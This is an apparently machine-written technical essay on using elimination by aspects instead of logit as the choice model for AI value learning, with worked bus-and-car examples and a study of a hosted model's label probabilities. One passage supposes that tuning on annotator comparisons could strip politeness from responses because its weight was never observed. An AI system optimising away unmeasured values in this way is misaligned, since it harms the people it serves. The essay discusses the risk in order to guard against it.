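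Procaccia and colleagues also prove a more basic limit of pooled choices, which neither correction overcomes. Suppose all members of one population choose b rather than a in two thirds of their choices. In another population, half of the people almost always choose b and the other half choose it a third of the time. The pooled percentages are identical, but the people who almost always choose b may value it without limit, so b's average value in the second population could be anything above a certain level. No method can recover the average value unless the data record which choices came from the same person.

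### When an AI model supplies the choices

In both of these experiments, an AI model took the place of the annotators. If a value learner relies on such a model, the model's own response to near-duplicates matters. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested this for Jev, a commercial model that runs on its provider's servers. The user supplies some text, asks a question about it and lists the possible answers, and Jev assigns a probability to each one. The researchers, who work at the company AltSlate Labs, registered their hypotheses and analysis before making almost 300,000 calls.

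Jev sorted messages by what the writer wanted and news articles by topic. For each of 647 texts on which Jev had found both the correct label and the strongest wrong one plausible, the researchers compared the odds between those two labels with and without a third label on the list. On the two sets of messages, every type of added label shifted the logarithm of the odds, typically by 0.20 to 0.52, while repeated identical calls differed by 0.15 to 0.17. A shift of 0.3 would turn a probability of 70 per cent into 63 or 76 per cent, depending on its direction. Across all the bank messages, including the easy ones, most added labels changed Jev's top choice in only 5 or 6 per cent of cases.

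Adding an unrelated label clearly shifted the odds between the two original labels, even though Jev gave the new label at most 0.1 per cent of the probability. The original labels together lost almost nothing, so one of them must have gained. Rajput and colleagues did not test regularity, but this result implies that Jev violates it. No random utility model, including EBA, allows an existing option to gain probability when another is added.

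The most direct test of similarity added a paraphrase of the wrong label. Luce's rule predicts that the correct label's probability should fall from 0.66 to about 0.49, while EBA predicts no change if the paraphrase is an exact duplicate. The correct label's probability fell to 0.64, but the paraphrase received about a third of the probability that went to the two wrong labels, rather than half. Rajput and colleagues conclude that Jev lies between the two theories.

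That conclusion applies only to EBA with exact duplicates. If the paraphrase overlaps with the original label but has slightly less weight, a preference tree can reproduce all three average probabilities. When the correct label has a weight of 0.656, the wrong label must have a weight of 0.344 and its paraphrase 0.321, with 0.296 common to both. EBA can therefore describe what Jev does with a paraphrase on average, but not what it does with an unrelated label.

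A logit learner that treated Jev's probabilities as choices would make the traveller's error on a smaller scale. The paraphrase raised the log-odds of the correct label over the original wrong one by 0.37, compared with 0.60 for the car over the red bus. The shift was larger, at 0.57, when the paraphrase came first on the list. Adding unrelated labels to the list also increased the typical shift, from 0.26 with four labels to 1.02 with 255.

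These figures may not carry over to preferences, since every text had a correct label and the study covered one version of one model. Two other models gave very different results on the same texts. The first scores each option separately and came close to Luce's rule, as its design requires. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label therefore took probability from the correct one. The second is an ordinary language model that reads all the options in its prompt, and adding a single label typically shifted the log-odds by 0.7 to 1.1.

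Rajput and colleagues also asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label. The ratios between the resulting scores hardly changed when they added other labels, so a value learner could compare them across lists. But the highest-scoring label was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than the label Jev chose from the whole list.

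## Elimination by aspects as a value learner's observation model

The logit learner makes these errors because its observation model takes no account of what the options share. One remedy is to put elimination by aspects (EBA) in place of logit and leave the rest of the learner as it is. Suppose that the learner has a list of aspects and knows which options have each of them, but does not know the weights, w. It starts with a prior probability P(w) for every possible set of weights. If the person has chosen x_1 from the choice set A_1, x_2 from A_2 and so on, Bayes' rule gives

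P(w | choices) ∝ P(w) · Π P(x_t | A_t, w),

where ∝ means "is proportional to", the product runs over all the choices, and the EBA formula supplies each P(x_t | A_t, w).

In the earlier example of the traveller with a car and two buses, suppose the car has weight 1, the aspects that the buses share have weight s, and each bus's colour has weight a. If she takes the car on 10 of every 21 trips when all three are available, EBA implies that s + 2a = 1.1, which many weights satisfy. If the buses share nothing, each has weight 0.55, and the learner concludes, as it would under logit, that she values the car far more. If the colours have almost no weight, each bus has a weight of nearly 1.1, which is more than the car's. Further choices from the same three options cannot distinguish these cases, so the learner's conclusion depends entirely on its prior.

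Choices between the car and one bus provide the missing constraint. If they split evenly, s + a = 1, which combined with the earlier equation gives s = 0.9 and a = 0.1. A hundred such choices, split evenly, favour these weights over the ones with no overlap by about 80 to 1. Choices between pairs alone would be consistent with any s between 0 and 1, so EBA corrects the logit learner's error only if the learner sees the same options in choice sets of different sizes.

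Several published studies contain parts of this proposal. Görür and colleagues calculated a posterior of this kind for choices between pairs, and inferred the aspects as well as the weights. Kohli and Jedidi mention two consumer studies. Peter Fader and Leigh McAlister used EBA in 1990 to model how shoppers respond to promotions, and Timothy Gilbride and Greg Allenby estimated it with Bayesian methods in 2006. In reward learning, Xu and colleagues simulated annotators who follow the simplest form of EBA, but the learners did not assume it. Bobu and colleagues kept logit and corrected it for similarity. None of these studies tests the whole proposal, in which a system infers the weights of aspects from someone's choices and then acts on those weights.

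### What the weights mean

To act on the posterior, the learner has to turn weights into a ranking of options. When there are two options, the one with the larger total weight wins more than half of the time, but with three or more, the option with the largest total may not be the most popular. Suppose that the car weighs 10 and each bus weighs 10.5, of which 9.5 comes from aspects that the two buses have in common. In a pair, the traveller chooses either bus over the car 51 per cent of the time. When all three are available, the weights add up to 21.5, counting the shared 9.5 once, and she chooses the car with probability 10/21.5, or 0.465, and each bus with probability 0.267. It is then unclear whether a system that books her trips should send the car or a bus.

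One answer is that elimination expresses her values. On a given morning one thing matters to her, such as being able to read on the way, and she wants an option that offers it. Tversky describes a sequence of aspects as a state of mind, which fits this reading. On this reading, no fixed value lies behind her choices, and the system should try to give her whatever she would have picked that morning. Without information about her state of mind, it does best by sending the option she picks most often. She would pick the car on 46.5 per cent of mornings and the red bus on 26.7 per cent, so it sends the car.

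Under this policy, if the blue bus breaks down, the red bus becomes the best guess, at 51 per cent, so the system oddly changes its booking because of a vehicle it was not going to send. The problem is that the policy counts only exact matches. On 53.5 per cent of mornings she would take one of the buses, and a bus of the wrong colour presumably disappoints her less than the wrong kind of vehicle. To allow for this, the system has to know how much worse her second choice is than her first, but EBA provides only the order. Kohli and Jedidi construct a score for each occasion, which gives an option 1/2 for having the first aspect on her list, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third and so on. This score ranks the options correctly, but so would many others with quite different gaps between the options.

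On the other reading, elimination is a shortcut. The traveller has stable values to which every aspect contributes, and she eliminates options because adding everything up is tedious. The system would then naturally maximise total weight, so it sends a bus whatever else is available. This requires that aspects come to mind in proportion to how much they matter to her. If an advertising campaign makes her think of colour twice as often, the learner will double the weight of colour, although colour matters to her no more than before. The layout of an information board also influences what people look up, so part of any inferred weight may come from the layout.

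Even if attention follows importance, total weight is an incomplete guide when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the system can book an option that weighs 10, or take an even chance of getting one that weighs 25 or one that weighs 1. The gamble has the higher average weight, 13 to 10. But when the options share no aspects, logit uses the logarithms of these weights as values, and on that scale the sure option scores higher, 2.3 to 1.6. Choices among sure options cannot show which scale is right, so the learner also has to observe choices between gambles, or ask the person.

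The problem is worse if the person always considers aspects in the same order. A learner that assumes additive values can then fit her choices perfectly and still learn little about how much more she cares about one thing than another. With three attributes that each option either has or lacks, weights of 4, 2 and 1 rank all the options exactly as weights of 100, 2 and 1 do. A system choosing between a 10 per cent chance of the first attribute and the second attribute for certain would take the certain one with the first set of weights (2 against 0.4) and the chance with the second set (10 against 2). In their study of laptop ratings, Kohli and Jedidi warn against treating such weights as measures of worth. They also ran a standard method for fitting additive models on simulated lexicographic rankings that contained errors. The method usually gave all but one attribute a weight of zero, and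 it never gave more than two a positive weight.

There is some evidence on which reading is right, but it is mixed. Kohli and Jedidi cite a 1988 study of public policies, job applicants and benefit plans, in which Tversky and his collaborators compared choice with *matching*, where people adjust one option until it is as good as another. People relied on the most important attribute more when they chose than when they matched, even though each option had only two attributes. If the same person gives different answers to the two questions, at least one answer does not express a stable set of values. This favours the shortcut reading, though it does not show that the choices are less trustworthy than the matches.

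Aimee Drolet and Mary Frances Luce found that people also use lexicographic rules when they have emotional reasons to avoid trade-offs. A parent who refuses to weigh a child's safety against the price of a car may be avoiding an unpleasant trade-off, or may believe that safety comes first. If the parent does believe this, a learner that modeled the choice as a sum, in which a low enough price could make up for less safety, would get the parent's values wrong.

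### How accurate elimination is

If elimination is a shortcut, the learner needs to know how often it leads people away from what they value. Researchers have studied this mainly by simulation. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) compared ten ways of choosing among two, five or eight options with two, five or eight attributes. They defined an option's true value as the weighted sum of its attributes. Their version of EBA goes through the attributes in order of importance and rejects every option that falls below a cutoff on the current attribute.

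A rule's accuracy is the share of the gap in value between a random choice and the best option that the rule closes. If a random choice is worth 500 on average and the best option 700, a rule that averages 630 is 65 per cent accurate. Without time pressure, elimination scored between 65 and 70 per cent and took an average of 85 mental steps, such as reading a number or comparing two. Calculating every weighted sum took 160. With a limit of 50 steps, elimination's accuracy fell only to 56 per cent, while the weighted sum's fell to about 20 per cent in one of the four environments. Under this limit, elimination was the most accurate of the ten rules in three of the four environments. Someone who has to decide quickly may therefore get closer to what she wants by eliminating options than by trying to weigh everything.

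A mixed rule, which eliminates options until at most three remain and then calculates weighted sums, did well in every environment when there was enough time. Payne's earlier experiments suggest that people often choose this way. A value learner could use EBA as its observation model for the shortlist and logit for the choice among the finalists. It would need separate evidence for each stage, because it should infer something different from an option that loses on the shortlist than from one that never reaches it.

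Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *Regions of rationality*, compared how often simple rules and multiple regression pick the best option. Regression estimates the best weights from past data. In 20 simulated environments, elimination in order of importance found the best of three options 54 per cent of the time and regression 59 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Elimination did as well as regression or slightly better in the noisiest environments, but was 11 to 20 percentage points behind in the most predictable ones.

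They also used four real data sets, two on professional golfers and one each on economics PhD programmes and digital cameras. Averaged over choices of the best of two, three and four options, elimination was right 70 per cent of the time and regression 76 per cent. For cameras, elimination was ahead by one percentage point. For the ranking of golfers, elimination found the best of four 49 per cent of the time and regression 65 per cent.

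Part of the gap comes from the thresholds. The elimination rule used only whether an option was in the upper or lower half on each attribute, whereas regression used the exact figures. When regression was limited to the same information, its accuracy dropped to 47 per cent in the simulations and 64 per cent on the real data, below elimination in both cases. The comparison also favours elimination because the simulations gave it the correct order of importance, while regression had to estimate its weights from 20 cases.

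*Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-attribute Choice* (Baucells, Carrasco and Hogarth, 2005) explains that a rule that ignores so much does this well because, in many pairs of options, one *cumulatively dominates* the other. This means that if we count how many attributes each option has, going from the most important attribute to the least, the dominating option's count is never lower. For example, an option with the first and third attributes has counts of 1, 1 and 2, so it dominates an option with the second and third, which has counts of 0, 1 and 2. The dominating option has at least as high a weighted sum, whatever the exact weights, and elimination in order of importance is certain to choose an option that cumulatively dominates all the others.

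Cumulative dominance is common. If two options have three independent attributes, each present half of the time, one option cumulatively dominates the other 97 per cent of the time. The only exception is a pair in which one option has only the most important attribute and the other has only the remaining two. With ten such attributes, one option still cumulatively dominates the other 67 per cent of the time, whereas one is at least as good as the other on every attribute only 11 per cent of the time.

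The two readings of elimination therefore agree about most choices of this kind. They differ when an important attribute favors one option and several lesser attributes favor another. *Simple Models for Multiattribute Choice with Many Alternatives*, an earlier paper by Hogarth and Karelaia, reports that elimination works very well under a range of conditions when true preferences are additive. When lesser attributes can easily make up for an important one, elimination does less well than counting each option's attributes and using elimination only to break ties. According to *Why Do Simple Heuristics Perform Well in Choices with Binary Attributes?*, the two rules complement each other, in that one is correct when the other is wrong or does not apply. A learner could compare the two rules' recommendations and question the person only when they differ.

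All these figures are for elimination in a fixed order, which is more accurate than Tversky's version. If three attributes have weights 5, 3 and 2, a person who follows the fixed order always chooses the option with the first and third over the one with the second and third. Under EBA she does so 5/8 of the time. In earlier simulations that Payne and colleagues describe, a form of elimination that ignored the importance of attributes was only about 30 per cent accurate. The simulations of individual preferences also assume that true value is a weighted sum, so they show how closely elimination approximates such a sum, not whether people's values have that form.

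### Aspects that every option has

A learner can infer an aspect's weight from choices only if at least one choice set contains both an option that has the aspect and an option that lacks it. EBA ignores any aspect that all or none of the options in a set have, so without such a set the posterior for the aspect's weight is the same as the prior. This is true even if every option has the aspect on some occasions and no option has it on others.

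Suppose the traveller has only ever been offered safe vehicles, and the learner knows the car's aspects other than safety weigh 10. A company now offers an unsafe bus whose aspects weigh 12. If safety weighs nothing to her, she will choose the car 10/22, or 45 per cent, of the time. If safety weighs 100, she will choose the car 110/122, or 90 per cent, of the time. Her past choices fit both possibilities equally well, so a system that maximises total weight might send the bus.

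Logit has the same weakness when it calculates values from features, because a feature that all the options share adds the same amount to every value and cancels out. The danger is greatest when a system can create new options instead of picking from those that people have seen. If all the responses that annotators compare are polite, the comparisons contain no information about how much politeness matters, and tuning may remove politeness to gain something the annotators did reward.

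The learner can fix this by including options that lack the aspect. Where real options would be harmful, it has to use hypothetical ones, although people may answer differently than they would choose in practice. It can also ask directly how much the aspect matters. Until it has evidence, it can give the aspect's weight a broad prior and avoid options that lack something all the earlier options had.

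### One slip and the true weights

Under EBA, the traveller never chooses plain Paris over Paris with a dollar, because plain Paris has no aspect that the other trip lacks. If she once clicks on plain Paris by mistake, that choice has probability zero under any weights, so the product in the posterior is zero for all of them, including the true ones. A learner that can add aspects to its list will instead explain the mistake by adding a spurious aspect to plain Paris, such as not having to carry cash.

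The usual correction assumes that she picks at random on a small fraction ε of occasions:

P′(x | A) = (1 − ε) · P(x | A) + ε / n,

where n is the number of options in A. With ε at 1 per cent, the value that Görür and colleagues used, she takes plain Paris by mistake with probability 0.005. Compare this with the hypothesis that she dislikes carrying cash as much as she likes the dollar, under which she takes each trip half of the time. A single slip favours the wrong hypothesis by 100 to 1. Each time she takes the dollar, the odds move back by a factor of 1.99, so seven such choices outweigh the slip.

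An ε of 1 per cent may be too low. The Caltech students picked the clearly better of two lotteries 95 or 96 per cent of the time, which implies an ε of 8 to 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, one slip favours the wrong hypothesis by only 10 to 1, and four ordinary choices outweigh it. A learner can estimate ε by occasionally including a clearly worse option.

A constant error rate makes people as likely to turn down a free thousand dollars as a free dollar. Giving each option a small private aspect, one no other option shares, avoids this. If each trip has a private aspect that weighs 0.05 and a dollar weighs 1, the traveller turns down one dollar with probability 0.05/1.1, or 4.5 per cent, and 20 dollars with probability 0.05/20.1, or 0.25 per cent. But the private aspects must stay small, because they also make exact copies slightly different, and a long list of copies would again draw choices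 away from the other options.

### Long texts and action sequences

So far the learner has been given a list of aspects, but nobody has such a list for a page of text or a robot's movements, and the methods that infer aspects from choices have worked on a handful of options. If the list has no aspect for the meaning two paraphrases share, the learner treats them as unrelated and makes the logit learner's error. The learner also cannot represent a difference between two texts if the list gives them the same aspects, even if that difference matters a lot to the reader.

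The prior also depends on how the list divides things into aspects. Suppose the list contains both "bus" and "public transport", and all the public transport on offer is by bus. The two aspects always eliminate the same options, so they act as one aspect with their combined weight. If every listed aspect has a prior expected weight of 1, this combined aspect has an expected weight of 2, only because it has two names. Kohli and Jedidi observe that EBA assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives for the selection of aspects, though not for options. Duplicates are therefore a problem among the listed aspects rather than among the options. The problem is less serious there, because the learner can infer the combined weight from the choices and correct the prior.

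Kohli and Jedidi also suggest that the weight of a complicated aspect, such as "affordable", could depend on a product's price, maintenance costs and lifespan. A neural network could calculate such weights for texts, but the learner would lose some of the clarity that makes aspects attractive.

For action sequences, EBA can require less computation than logit. A robot may have a million possible paths across a room, and computing logit probabilities requires summing the exponentials of all their values. Under EBA, paths with the same aspects are duplicates, and ten aspects allow at most 1,024 combinations. The learner can calculate a probability for each combination the robot can achieve and divide it equally among the paths that have it. This may not describe how a person guides the robot's arm, though, since nobody considers a million paths before moving.

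### Comparison with other models of similarity

Other models can also take account of near-duplicates, including nested logit, the context-dependent model and *correlated probit*, a form of probit in which the errors of any two options can be correlated. To compare them with EBA, we give the car and each bus equal chances in every pair, and set each model's parameters so that the traveller drives 48 per cent of the time when there are two buses. For probit, this requires a correlation of about 0.98 between the two buses' errors. The second column of the table gives the car's probability with seven more buses and the same parameters.

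| Model | Car's probability with nine buses | Calculation for n options | What the learner can read as value |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBA | 0.36 | One fraction for a pair; for larger sets, a calculation over every group that can survive, up to 2^n − 1 groups, but much simpler on a tree | A weight for each aspect, and a total for each option that ranks pairs |
| Nested logit | 0.43 | A direct formula, once the groups are known | One number for each option |
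| Correlated probit | 0.44 | No direct formula beyond small sets; usually simulation, with up to n(n − 1)/2 correlations | One average value for each option |
| Context-dependent model | 0.93 | A direct formula, with n(n − 1) pulls | A value that changes with the choice set |

The first three models all predict that adding buses will take a few more trips from the car. Which of them is closest depends on how often the traveller chooses by colour alone. The context-dependent model is far off because its pulls add up, but it is the only one of the four that can reproduce the attraction effect, so a learner may still need it if its data come from shops that use decoys.

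Nested logit seems to give the clearest answer to the question of what to maximise, but that answer depends on treating the random errors as noise. In the example where each bus weighs 10.5 and the car 10, nested logit reproduces all the choice probabilities if the value u of each bus exceeds the car's by 0.05 and λ is 0.13. A learner that maximises u would therefore send a bus, although the traveller chooses the car most often. If the errors are real changes in what she wants from one morning to the next, maximising u gives her the wrong vehicle on many mornings, for the same reason that maximising total weight does. Probit raises the same question, because any random utility model can represent either mistakes or changing tastes, and the choice probabilities are the same in both cases.

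Nested logit is easier to calculate, so it is preferable when the options fall into obvious groups, as paraphrases of a few different answers do. EBA is more useful when features cut across the groups. A red car added to the traveller's options would share one aspect with the other car and another with the red bus, and the learner can predict from the existing weights how much choice probability each of them would lose. Nested logit has to group the red car with the cars or with the red vehicles, unless the analyst lets it belong partly to both. When the data consist only of paired comparisons, EBA takes hardly more computation than Bradley–Terry, so most of the effort goes into finding the aspects.
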